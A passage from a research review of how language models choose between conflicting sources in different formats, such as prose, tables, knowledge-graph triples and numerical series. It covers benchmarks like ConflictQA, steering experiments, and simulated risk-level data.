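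The increases in DCR also don't match the sizes of the attention gaps. Infoboxes paired with tables had an average gap of nearly zero, but their DCR rose by 8 points in Qwen and 9 points in Llama, the second-largest increase in each model. Infoboxes paired with prose had one of the largest gaps and gained the least in both models. If the intervention worked by removing a difference in attention between formats, the infobox and table pair should have gained the least. One possible explanation is that individual prompts had large gaps in opposite directions, perhaps because of the order of the sources, and these canceled out in the average.

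Liu and colleagues do not report two controls that would help here. The first would equalize attention between two prose sources. If the DCR rose just as much, the intervention would be a general way to get models to mention both sources, not specific to format. The second would rescale the weights by the same amounts in random directions, to check whether equal attention matters or whether any disturbance makes answers less one-sided.

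They suggest, but didn't test, that the direction of the preference is harder to change because it comes from pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. One intervention failed to change the FPR, but that could have many other causes, including later instruction training and the extra detail in the prose. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training small models on the same facts with different proportions of prose and tables, then comparing their preferences. Comparing a model before and after instruction training would be easier and would at least show whether the preference already existed when pretraining ended.

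Rescaling might also fail to change the choice because the question comes after the two sources in the answer prompt. The values the model stores for the question can therefore carry information from the sources, and the formula leaves the weights on the question unchanged.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found evidence of such a stored trace in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a one-sentence document, such as a false statement that France's capital is Tokyo, and had it answer a question. They then removed the document from the model's stored state and asked the model whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. Removing the document never changed the reply, but the reply always changed when they replaced the stored state of the question and answer with that of another run, in which the same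 answer had come from the other source. In the two smaller models, shifting the stored values during answer generation also changed which source supplied the answer, though less reliably. The models were choosing between a document and memory, so the same may not hold for two documents.

### Internal directions that select a source

Other work from 2026 changes a model's activations, the vectors it passes from layer to layer. Researchers typically average the activations from two kinds of runs and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and adding it to the activations during a new run can push the model toward one kind of behavior.

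The conflicts in *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) are the closest to those that Liu and colleagues studied. Assefa and Cho gave two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, pairs of documents with incompatible answers. In Qwen, one direction almost perfectly separated answers that followed the first document from answers that followed the second, even when the documents swapped places in the prompt. Without steering, Qwen followed the second document in 51.5% of 200 test prompts. Adding the direction raised this share to 74.7% of one-sided answers, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%, while random directions had almost no effect. Steering had a far weaker effect in Gemma, where it changed 28 of 960 answers.

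A different direction in a later layer was associated with telling the user about the conflict. Assefa and Cho tested it on 109 prompts where Qwen had given a one-sided answer despite an instruction to describe any disagreement. At the strongest setting, this direction made the model acknowledge the conflict in 29 cases, and combining it with a third direction raised the number to 46. Choosing a source and disclosing a conflict therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this very small model. That would be consistent with an intervention raising the DCR without changing the FPR much.

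Yang and colleagues used steering to counter the bias toward earlier evidence. They recorded a model's activations for each piece of evidence alone and for all of it together, then pushed the combined activations toward the average of the separate ones. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%, but GPT-OSS-20B's rose only from 63.2% to 64.1%. The method needs no labels for the preferred source, so it might also reduce a preference for a format, but Yang and colleagues didn't try this.

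*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that shifts answers between the prompt and the model's memory. Its four main models include the three from the attention experiment. In its "cross-format" test, the researchers fit the direction on one-sentence false claims and apply it to longer passages that make the same claims, so both formats are prose. For one of the main datasets, they chose a version without tables or lists.

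None of these four studies tests whether format affects which claim the model accepts. Assefa and Cho's method could be adapted to test this by labeling answers by whether they follow the prose or the table, instead of the first or second document. If the resulting direction also separated answers that follow a long prose source from those that follow a short one, it would probably reflect length more than layout.

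## Passages against knowledge-graph triples when one answer is known to be right

Liu and colleagues scored each answer by the claim it matched, whether or not that claim was true. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a benchmark in which every question has a known correct answer. Zhao and colleagues gave 12 language models text passages and knowledge-graph triples that supported different answers, and measured how often the models still answered correctly. When a question needed only one of the two sources, false triples lowered accuracy more than false passages did in every model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have a "systematic bias toward believing concise KG triples" when they answer directly. That seems to contradict a matched comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which the prose and the triples were meant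 to have identical entries and the models favored the prose.

The benchmark shares its name, ConflictQA, with an older dataset that Xie, Zhang and colleagues describe in *LLM Knowledge Conflict*. The older dataset sets a model's memory against outside evidence. In one item, George Rankin is a photographer in the model's memory and a politician in the evidence. *EvidentialRAG* (July 2026) still uses the name for the older dataset, so a score "on ConflictQA" can refer to either.

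### How the benchmark creates conflicts

Zhao and colleagues took their questions from WebQSP and CWQ, two collections whose answers come from Freebase, a large knowledge graph that closed in 2016. For each question, they searched the graph for chains of triples leading from the question's subject to the correct answer. Three people judged each chain, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed that it answered the question.

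Each true passage comes from the Wikipedia article about the answer rather than the one about the subject. If the question were where Hanne Brekke was born and the answer were Bergen, the passage would be the introduction to the article on Bergen. GPT-4o then checked whether each passage supported the triples. If the Bergen introduction didn't mention Brekke, GPT-4o would make a minimal edit to add the missing fact.

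To create the conflict, GPT-4o proposed plausible wrong answers, as many as there were right ones. The researchers put these into the triples in place of the right answers, and GPT-4o wrote Wikipedia-style passages based on the altered triples. With Stavanger as the wrong answer, the Brekke question would appear in three conditions:

| Condition | Triples support | Passages support |
|---|---|---|
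| No conflict | Bergen | Bergen |
| False triples | Stavanger | Bergen |
| False passages | Bergen | Stavanger |

Each of these 802 single-source questions can be answered from either source alone. The models saw each question in both conflict conditions, with the sources in both orders, making four prompts per question. The main experiment by Liu and colleagues lacked this counterbalancing. A model unaffected by format or any other difference between the passages and the triples should be equally accurate in the two conflict conditions.

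The models' prior knowledge can't easily explain why accuracy is lower in one conflict condition than in the other, because it would make the correct answer more likely in both. This matters because many of the facts are well known, and Zhao and colleagues describe no filter for facts that the models already know.

Another 430 questions require the model to combine the sources. One asks in which city the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. A passage attributes the quotation to Richard Nixon, and a triple gives his place of death as New York City. A false 213-word passage about Los Angeles conflicts with the triple by saying that Nixon died there.

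The labels "right" and "wrong" are imperfect. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 100 WebQSP answers and 300 CWQ answers by hand and judged 52% and 49.3% correct, respectively. WebQSP gives "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. *Delegate or Pay* (2026) also reports that, of 50 answers by an AI agent that CWQ's labels counted as wrong, about half were not the agent's mistakes.

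The three human judges in ConflictQA probably caught errors like the one about Murray. An outdated fact could get past them more easily because an old triple supports it, so some answers labeled false may be true. This makes the accuracy figures less reliable, but it doesn't account for a large difference between the two conflict conditions, which use the same questions and labels.

### Accuracy on single-source questions

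The prompt warned the models that the triples and texts might conflict. The main measure is exact match, the share of questions for which the model's set of answers is identical to the correct set. The table shows exact match for all 12 models, averaged over the two orders. The last three are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

| Model | No conflict | False triples | False passages |
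|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.28% | 7.61% | 52.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.75% | 19.20% | 41.15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.80% | 32.67% | 48.96% |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 65.59% | 13.47% | 47.07% |
| Mistral-Large-2512 | 78.18% | 29.30% | 32.17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.41% | 30.30% | 53.43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.17% | 36.41% | 43.77% |
| GPT-4o | 85.41% | 32.67% | 46.57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.28% | 32.05% | 51.88% |
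| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 79.18% | 32.61% | 48.69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.30% | 33.23% | 40.15% |
| o3-mini | 86.91% | 38.03% | 52.56% |

All 12 models do worse with false triples than with false passages. The difference is 45 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 20 points for GPT-5.1. For Mistral-Large it is only 3 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 802 questions.

Several of these models date from late 2025 and are newer than any that Liu and colleagues tested. When the triples are false, they are more accurate than the small models, but even GPT-5.1, which was right 87% of the time without a conflict, got fewer than a third of the questions right.

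For the most vulnerable model, the order of the sources matters less than their format. With false triples, Qwen3-8B's exact match was about 9 points higher when the correct evidence came first. Order changed GPT-5.1's exact match by less than a point in both conditions. It changed GPT-4o's by 10 points when the triples were false, but averaging over both orders removes this effect from the comparison.

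### Wrong answers and answers that list both

Exact match can't distinguish accepting the false claim from reporting both claims. If the correct answer is Bergen, "Bergen or Stavanger" scores zero, the same as "Stavanger". A fall in exact match therefore isn't direct evidence that a model accepted the false claim.

Zhao and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit and makes a rough separation possible. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gives). Because each question has as many wrong answers as right ones, a response that lists all of them has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1:

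```
F1 for listing everything = 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3
exact match               = 0

share listing both ≈ (mean F1 − exact match) / (2/3)
```

For GPT-5.1 with false triples, F1 is 46.74% and exact match is 32.05%, so roughly 22% of its answers listed both claims. The next table gives this estimate for five models. The last column is the format preference ratio (FPR) for triples over passages, with the two conflict conditions pooled.

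| Model | False triples: right / both / wrong | False passages: right / both / wrong | FPR, triples over passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 32 / 22 / 46% | 52 / 25 / 23% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 33 / 33 / 35% | 47 / 36 / 18% | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Large-2512 | 29 / 37 / 34% | 32 / 44 / 24% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 / 21 / 71% | 52 / 36 / 12% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 / 26 / 54% | 41 / 33 / 25% | 0.68 |

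These are estimates. A response that gives one of two correct answers also has a higher F1 than exact match, so the formula counts it as listing both. This matters little for GPT-5.1, whose F1 and exact match differ by 3 points without a conflict, but it matters a lot for Llama-3.1-8B, where they differ by 17. The "wrong" share also includes mistakes unrelated to either source. If these are about equally common in both conditions, they push the ratio toward 0.5.

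Even so, answers that list both claims don't account for the result. GPT-5.1 gave them about equally often in the two conditions, but its entirely wrong answers were twice as common when the triples were false. The estimate also makes Mistral-Large's near-tie look less like a lack of preference between the formats. Mistral-Large listed both claims more often when the passages were false, which lowered its exact match in that condition, but it still gave more entirely wrong answers when the triples were false.

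### Unequal evidence on the two sides

The models therefore followed the triples more often, but this doesn't show that they preferred the layout, because no condition presents the same content in both formats. A single-source question comes with fewer than two triples on average, and each is a step toward the answer. The true passages average 390 tokens, mostly about something else. In the Brekke example, a model would have to notice one added clause about an engineer in a passage on Bergen's history and population, while the triple would contain only her name, the relation and the city.

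The true and false passages also differ from each other. Wikipedia's editors wrote most of the text in the true passages, while GPT-4o wrote the false ones to fit the altered triples. The false passages are about 15% shorter.

Whether a person or a language model wrote a passage can strongly affect which answer a model accepts. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) paired Wikipedia passages with model-written passages of similar length, using cases where only one of the two led to the correct answer. When that was the Wikipedia passage, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models answered correctly at most 22% of the time. The model-written passages tended to be more similar to the question, and the bias toward them was stronger when the gap in similarity was larger.

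If the models in ConflictQA have the same bias, it would lower accuracy in both conflict conditions, because false passages would be unusually convincing against true triples and true passages would be unusually weak against false ones. The first effect would make passages look more persuasive relative to triples, and the second would make them look less persuasive. The published results don't show which effect is larger. Having GPT-4o write both the true and the false passages from their triples would remove the problem.

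### Questions that need both sources

The combined-source questions have two conflict conditions, each with its own baseline. The researchers either start with passages that contain the correct answer and add false triples, or start with triples that contain it and add false passages. The table gives exact match for eight of the models with and without the false evidence.

| Model | Answer in passages: no conflict → false triples | Answer in triples: no conflict → false passages |
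|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% → 8.1% | 78.6% → 47.0% |
| Mistral-Large-2512 | 47.9% → 29.8% | 72.1% → 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.8% → 26.7% | 74.2% → 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% → 33.7% | 80.0% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.1% → 33.7% | 82.8% → 55.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 43.5% → 34.9% | 76.5% → 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 54.9% → 37.0% | 81.9% → 39.3% |
| o3-mini | 48.1% → 37.7% | 74.7% → 48.6% |

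Relative to the baseline, false passages mislead the three reasoning models more than false triples do. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking loses 33% of its correct answers to false triples and 52% to false passages. The same pattern occurs in five of the nine other models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-Large, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a reversal specific to reasoning models.

The reversal also depends on measuring the fall in accuracy in relative terms. In 11 of the 12 models, the remaining accuracy is still higher when the triples are true and the passages are false. In the other, Mistral-Large, the two figures are about a point apart.

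With no contradiction in the prompt, every model was 21 to 42 points more accurate when the answer was in the triples than when it was in the passages. Some of the apparent preference for triples could come from models missing the answer in a passage. The single-source questions don't allow the same check, because both formats contain the answer when there is no conflict.

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, found a similar advantage for triples when no claims conflicted. They gave models either a human-written document or the triples that annotators had extracted from it. On questions about a single fact from Wikipedia documents, GPT-4 was right 59.2% of the time with the document and 75.5% with the triples. But they generated the questions from those triples, so the triples contained what each question needed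 and much less other information than the documents did, an advantage that ConflictQA's triples share.

### Reasoning step by step

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. When the triples were false, this prompting improved exact match on both kinds of question in 11 of the 12 models, while o3-mini did slightly worse.

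This could mean that reasoning helps models identify the false source, or only that it makes them trust prose more. Either change would improve their results in this condition, because the passages are always true. The condition with false passages can distinguish the two explanations, because trusting prose there is a mistake.

In that condition, chain-of-thought prompting led Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B to make more errors, which suggests that it mostly shifted them toward the prose answer. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning models improved there too, so a shift toward prose can't fully explain their gains. They may have evaluated the evidence better or relied more on knowledge from training. They may also have given one answer more often instead of listing both, which would raise exact match whenever that answer was correct.

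Zhao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode, and for this model at least, thinking seems to have moved answers from the triples to the passages. On combined-source questions, thinking raised accuracy with false triples from 26.7% to 37.0% but lowered accuracy with false passages from 51.9% to 39.3%, even though it improved accuracy in both no-conflict baselines. The single-source questions show the same pattern more weakly, with a gain of 3 points and a loss of 13, though there thinking also lowered the baseline by 7 points.

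The Nixon question shows how that can happen. Asked directly, GPT-4o answered "Los Angeles, New York City". With chain-of-thought prompting, it noted the contradiction, cited the "detailed context provided in the text", judged the text more reliable and answered only "Los Angeles". Zhao and colleagues found that models often justified their choice by citing the text's detail when the passages were false. With XoT, a two-stage prompt the researchers propose, GPT-4o answered "New York City". The written reasoning may not reveal what caused the choice, but detail is a plausible reason for the shift. A fuller account is probably somewhat better evidence in most settings, but GPT-4o had invented the detail in this passage.

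Exact match gives the direct answer zero because it includes Los Angeles, and it also gives the chain-of-thought answer zero, so it doesn't show that the second is worse. F1 falls from 2/3 to 0. A user would learn from the direct answer that the sources disagree, but would only be misinformed by the chain-of-thought answer.

### Why the two studies disagree about triples

In the matched comparison by Liu and colleagues, models favored triples in only about a third of the one-sided answers on average. Both this study and ConflictQA tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models can't be the only reason their results differ. Qwen3-8B's FPR for triples over prose was 0.38 in the matched comparison and about 0.86 in ConflictQA. Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.32 in the matched comparison and about 0.68 in ConflictQA.

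The number of facts does not explain this difference. Liu and colleagues found that triples did better against prose as their number rose. Qwen3-8B followed the prose when there were four triples and the triples when there were twelve. ConflictQA's single-source questions have fewer than two triples on average, so if quantity were decisive, triples should have done worse there than in the matched comparison.

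The prose probably matters more. The persuasive texts that Liu and colleagues took from ConflictBank can be entirely about the claim, like the news report on Marie-France de Rose's seat in the European Parliament. In ConflictQA, the false passage about Los Angeles calls the city "the place of death for notable figures such as Richard Nixon" and is otherwise about the city. The true passages have the same structure. A model could reasonably favor a whole article about the claim over a few triples, but favor a triple that answers the question over a passing remark.

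The triples in the two studies also differ in how relevant they are to the question. In ConflictQA, people checked that each chain of triples answers the question. In the conversions by Liu and colleagues, many triples have little to do with the question, such as the one giving the number of votes de Rose received. If relevance matters as much across formats as Wan and colleagues found it did between web pages, it would favor triples in ConflictQA and prose in the study by Liu and colleagues, even if models preferred neither format.

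Liu and colleagues also used a different prompt from Zhao and colleagues. Theirs asked for a concise answer and didn't mention a conflict, while Zhao and colleagues warned of one and accepted several answers. It isn't obvious which format a warning would favor. Reasoning could also contribute to the difference in Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without a thinking phase. Zhao and colleagues group it with the models that don't specialize in reasoning, and Liu and colleagues don't specify the mode. If it was thinking in their experiment, that might have shifted its preference toward prose, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek-V3.2. But Llama-3.1-8B, which has no thinking mode, also preferred different formats in the two studies.

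Memory is hard to rule out as an explanation. Liu and colleagues tried to remove questions that the models could already answer, whereas memory supports the correct answer throughout ConflictQA. Pooling ConflictQA's two conflict conditions should cancel most of that effect. But in the condition most like Liu and colleagues' experiment, model-written passages compete with triples that are always true, so memory favors the triples. In the other condition, the triples are false and memory favors the passages, but those passages come mainly from Wikipedia. Memory therefore favors the triples whenever ConflictQA tests them against model-written prose.

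A fairly small change to the benchmark would test whether the prose explains the disagreement. The 802 single-source questions could keep their triples, while one model rewrites every passage as an article about the subject, whether the answer it supports is true or false. If the disagreement comes from the passages, the triples should lose most of their lead. A second version could reduce each passage to one sentence, such as "Hanne Brekke was born in Bergen." If the triples still led by a wide margin over a sentence with the same content, their layout would be a much better explanation than it is now.

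## Written summaries against numerical series in simulated data

ConflictQA's results are hard to interpret because the models may have learned the answers in training and because the true and false passages come from different writers. A simulated benchmark from August 2026 avoids both problems by using invented facts and generating all its prose from templates. Each item concerns the risk level of an unnamed system. One source lists the level minute by minute, the other describes it in words, and the two support opposite answers. The researchers tested seven small open-weight models: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

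### How one series becomes two sources

The researchers generate each series backward. They choose an outcome, HIGH or LOW, and draw the risk level y for the minute after the series ends. They then work back through 16 one-minute readings:

```
y = 0.5 + m (HIGH)  or  0.5 − m (LOW),   m between 0.35 and 0.45

x16 = y − s − noise
xt  = x(t+1) − s + noise,   for t = 15, 14, ..., 1
```

The slope s, the average change per minute, is drawn from the range -0.05 to 0.05. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers discard any series that leaves the range from 0 to 1.

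The last reading is almost always close to y, so a model can answer correctly by checking whether that reading is above 0.5. The trend usually points the same way. The researchers drew slopes from the same range for both outcomes so that the trend wouldn't reveal the answer, but discarding out-of-range series partly undoes this. A series that fell by 0.05 a minute toward a level of 0.9 would have to start at about 1.7, so it would be discarded. The remaining HIGH series should therefore mostly rise, and the LOW ones should mostly fall.

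A template turns a series into a summary of its starting level, trend and final level. One summary starts with risk just below the threshold, describes a moderate fall and ends with risk "settling at a low level". To create a conflict, the researchers take the other source from a second series with the opposite outcome. The prompt states that both sources cover the same period, so they can't both be right, whereas many ConflictBank pairs can.

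The two sources are equivalent only in the loose sense. The summary contains no risk values, and its closing words almost match one of the answer options, "high" or "low". The series gives 16 exact values, which the model must compare with 0.5. Each line of the series has a time and a value, so its layout is closer to an infobox than to a Wikipedia table.

The model has to choose between A and B, one meaning high and the other low. The researchers count the letter with the higher next-token probability as its answer. Each setting has 2,000 items, half for each outcome, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

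This procedure doesn't let the model reason or report both claims. The letter with the higher probability may also differ from what the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models, especially when a model is likely to refuse. This mismatch is probably a smaller problem here, because the questions are harmless and the prompt specifies a single-letter answer.

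### Qwen3 follows the numbers

In the basic conflict, the prompt doesn't indicate which source is right. If the numbers suggest high risk and the text suggests low risk, the prompt looks the same whichever source the researchers count as correct. Accuracy is therefore the share of answers that follow the source they chose. For a given order of the sources, accuracy when the text counts as correct and accuracy when the numbers do should add up to about 100%.

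All four Qwen3 models favored the numbers. When the text was correct, the larger ones' accuracy sometimes fell below 50%, but the researchers found no steady trend with model size within the Qwen3 family. Llama and Mistral leaned more toward the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. The researchers plot these accuracies in bar charts but don't give them in a table, so the direction of each preference is clearer than its strength.

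These preferences can't be predicted from the results Liu and colleagues found for other formats. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B clearly preferred prose to tables and infoboxes. That prose was long, detailed and persuasive, while a summary in the simulated data is a single vague sentence. This difference may explain why Qwen3-8B favors prose in their study but numbers in the simulated data. Its preference for numerical readings isn't evidence of a general preference for structured data.

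Most models were more likely to follow a source when it came last. The researchers add that the last position helps text much more than numbers, but this can't be true in percentage points if the two accuracies add up to 100%. Suppose a model follows the text 20% of the time when the text comes first and 50% when it comes last. It then follows the numbers 50% of the time when they come first and 80% when they come last. Both formats gain 30 points, and only the relative gain is larger for text.

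### Accuracy with one source

The researchers also gave the models only the correct source, to check that they could understand the evidence. All seven were very accurate. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation for Qwen3's results, since most of these models read the summaries almost perfectly and still followed the numbers when the two conflicted.

The check is less reassuring for Llama and Mistral, which were slightly less accurate with numbers alone. They may lean toward text because the numbers are harder for them to use. The sensitivity tests give more reason to suspect this. One test changed which letter meant high and which option came first, and another used series of 8 or 32 readings instead of 16. The table shows the average size of the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The conflict columns cover cases where the text is correct.

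| Model | Options changed: numbers alone | Options changed: text alone | Options changed: conflict | Length changed: numbers alone | Length changed: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 8 |

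When Mistral saw only the numbers, changing the answer options shifted its accuracy by 22 points on average, although the evidence stayed the same. Its use of numbers depends so much on the answer letters that misreading is hard to rule out. Llama and the smallest Qwen3 model have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Qwen3-4B, by contrast, read either source equally well under any set of options, but its choices between conflicting sources shifted by 20 points when the options changed. Some of its apparent format preference must therefore depend on the answer letters or their order.

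Changing the length of the series also moved Gemma's results on conflicting sources by 16 points, even though it still read each source correctly when given that source alone. The summary stays about the same length whether it describes 8 readings or 32, so a longer series adds numerical evidence without adding much prose. The published figures give the size of the change but not its direction, so they don't show whether Gemma favored the series more when it was longer.

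### Recency and reliability

Other settings add a cue that identifies the correct source. In the recency setting, the two sources cover different periods and the newer one is always right. In one prompt, the readings climb to 0.96 by 14:09, while a summary of the period from 14:26 to 14:33 describes a low risk. The question is about 14:34. These sources don't contradict each other, because the risk could have fallen between 14:09 and 14:26.

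The models followed the newer source much more consistently than they had followed either format. Gemma did so in both orders. The Qwen3 models were also very reliable, though some were more sensitive to order. Recency can evidently outweigh Qwen3's preference for numbers.

But the newer source also has timestamps closer to the time in the question, so a model could succeed by matching times without understanding which evidence is current. This shortcut can cause large errors. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, both with correct revision dates, and changed only their supposed download dates. In one condition, the older version had the same date as the question and the newer version had the following day's date. The other condition swapped these dates. Five open-weight models were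 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the matching date. The losses were larger on invented records, and they occurred with both prose and key-value pairs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages.

The simulation's reliability cues had less influence than recency in most models, but they were also less clear. An unreliable summary includes a note that it comes from partially corrupted data, while an unreliable series only has missing values marked "nan" ("not a number"). In one example, half of the eight readings are missing and the others are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16. The competing summary describes a high risk, and the researchers count it as correct. A careful reader could reasonably trust four low measurements over that summary, so a low score in this setting doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores reliability.

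Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, compared the two cues in invented scenarios where two observers disagree. They swapped the observers' track records while keeping everything else fixed, and separately varied the timing of the reported events. The table shows how far each change shifted the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Track records swapped | Event time changed |
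|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 58.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 99.8 |

When asked directly, each of these models identified the observer with the better record at least 98% of the time, but the Qwen models and GPT-5.4 hardly used this information. The other four gave reliability at least as much weight as recency. The simulation's finding that recency matters more than reliability therefore seems to hold for newer Qwen models, but not for language models in general. Repetition can also outweigh reliability cues, as in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), where it reversed models' preferences for credible sources.

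### An always-wrong forecast

The last setting pairs either the series or the summary with a prediction from an "external forecasting tool" that, according to the prompt, analyzed the same observations. The prediction is a single number, always on the wrong side of 0.5 by at least 0.15.

This setting produced the largest drop in accuracy. Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero when the forecast came after the correct evidence, but did substantially better when the evidence came last. Llama and Mistral accepted the forecast less often.

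A model that guessed at random or always answered A would score about 50%, because the two outcomes are equally common. With 2,000 items, a model guessing at random would almost never score below 45%. A model that scores near zero must therefore be working out which answer the forecast supports and consistently choosing it.

Trusting the forecast over a vague summary is defensible, because the forecast gives a value for the exact minute in the question and nothing in the prompt suggests that the tool is unreliable. It is much harder to justify trusting the forecast over the series, because a system with recent readings around 0.9 and typical changes of about 0.05 a minute is very unlikely to drop to 0.3 in the next minute.

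A preference for numbers doesn't fully explain the forecast's influence. It might contribute in Qwen3, but Gemma was also highly susceptible and had no strong preference between text and numbers. It is unclear why Llama and Mistral resisted the forecast. They may have treated it as wrong, or they may have been less able to use numerical information.

Newer models also rely heavily on faulty tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible errors into the tool results of 14 models. The models repeated the false content in 68% of cases with web search and 36% with code execution. In a follow-up, six models adopted 40% of false calculations when they came from the tool, but only 2% when the user supplied the same calculations and 4% when they appeared as background context. The models also had different access to tools in these conditions,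 so presenting the calculations as tool results may not be the only cause of the difference. For search results, a "Low" reliability label reduced adoption only from 75% to 70%. These errors mostly conflicted with what a model knew or could calculate, not with a second source in the prompt.

### Text against real measurements

Wang, Nan and Li (2026), in *Aligned, Conflicting, or Unspecified?*, paired real numerical series with real text. In 414 cases, the text states a change opposite to the recent trend. In one, temperatures in Paducah had been rising when a weather report predicted a sharp drop with the arrival of arctic air. Wang and colleagues had ten models forecast the next 12 values with and without the text. In the conflicting cases, the text helped seven models predict the direction of change correctly more often, but it reduced the size of the error in only four.

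Qwen3-8B, which favored numbers in the simulation, responded strongly to the text. In the 165 conflicting weather cases, the text raised the share of forecasts with the right direction from 48% to 67%. It also increased the model's error by about half, because the model often changed its forecast too much. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol got the direction right 87% of the time from the numbers alone and 85% of the time with the text.

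The two results for Qwen3-8B are compatible because a simulated summary describes the same past minutes as the series, whereas a weather report predicts the hours that the model has to forecast. The report more closely resembles the simulation's external forecast, which the Qwen3 models also tended to follow. Qwen3-8B may give a lot of weight to predictions, whether they are in numbers or prose.

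## Does the model simply read some formats better?

Misreading probably didn't cause Qwen3's preference for numbers in the simulated data. It is harder to rule out for tables, infoboxes and triples, where a model that misses the answer in one source can seem to prefer the other. Researchers can measure comprehension separately by giving a model one source at a time, in several formats.

A rough calculation shows how large a difference in comprehension would have to be. Let a and b be the shares of items that a model can answer from format A alone and from format B alone. Suppose the model picks at random when it can read both sources and otherwise follows the one it can read. If failures in the two formats are independent, then:

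```
share following A = a(1 − b) + ab/2
share following B = b(1 − a) + ab/2

FPR, A over B = (a − ab/2) / (a + b − ab)
```

If a model reads format A perfectly and reads a fraction b of format B, its format preference ratio (FPR) is 1 − b/2. For reading ability alone to produce the mean of 0.73 that Liu and colleagues found for prose over tables, models that read all the prose would have to fail on 46% of the tables. Smaller gaps in reading have little effect. A model that reads 95% of one format and 90% of the other would have an FPR of only 0.53.

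### The same table in different markup

Most single-source studies compare table formats with each other rather than comparing tables with prose. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open-weight models on 1,089 synthetic tables, each in six formats. Average accuracy was 81.2% with HTML, 81.0% with Markdown and 80.8% with comma-separated values (CSV), even though CSV cannot mark merged cells, which about 60% of the tables need.

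The way Kim and colleagues selected questions may have narrowed these gaps. They kept a question only if two small models both gave the same answer as the model that wrote it, which probably removed many questions that are hard to answer in some formats.

LaTeX was the exception at 77.7%, but most of its deficit came from invalid responses. These made up 2.67% of the total, compared with at most 0.15% for any other format. On a second set of tables, taken from Wikipedia and statistical reports, LaTeX scored 29.2%, almost the same as HTML at 29.5%.

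In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) tested models on tables from technical standards for mobile networks, many with footnotes or several levels of headings. They wrote 500 multiple-choice questions with the help of language models, and experts checked the questions. Each model answered every question 16 times and was scored on its most frequent answer.

| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown |
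|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemma-27B | 81.0% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Results vary far more between models than between markup formats. Five models do best with HTML and the two Llama models do best with Markdown, where the lead is two or three questions. Even Gemma's 3.4-point gap between HTML and JSON would produce an FPR of only 0.52.

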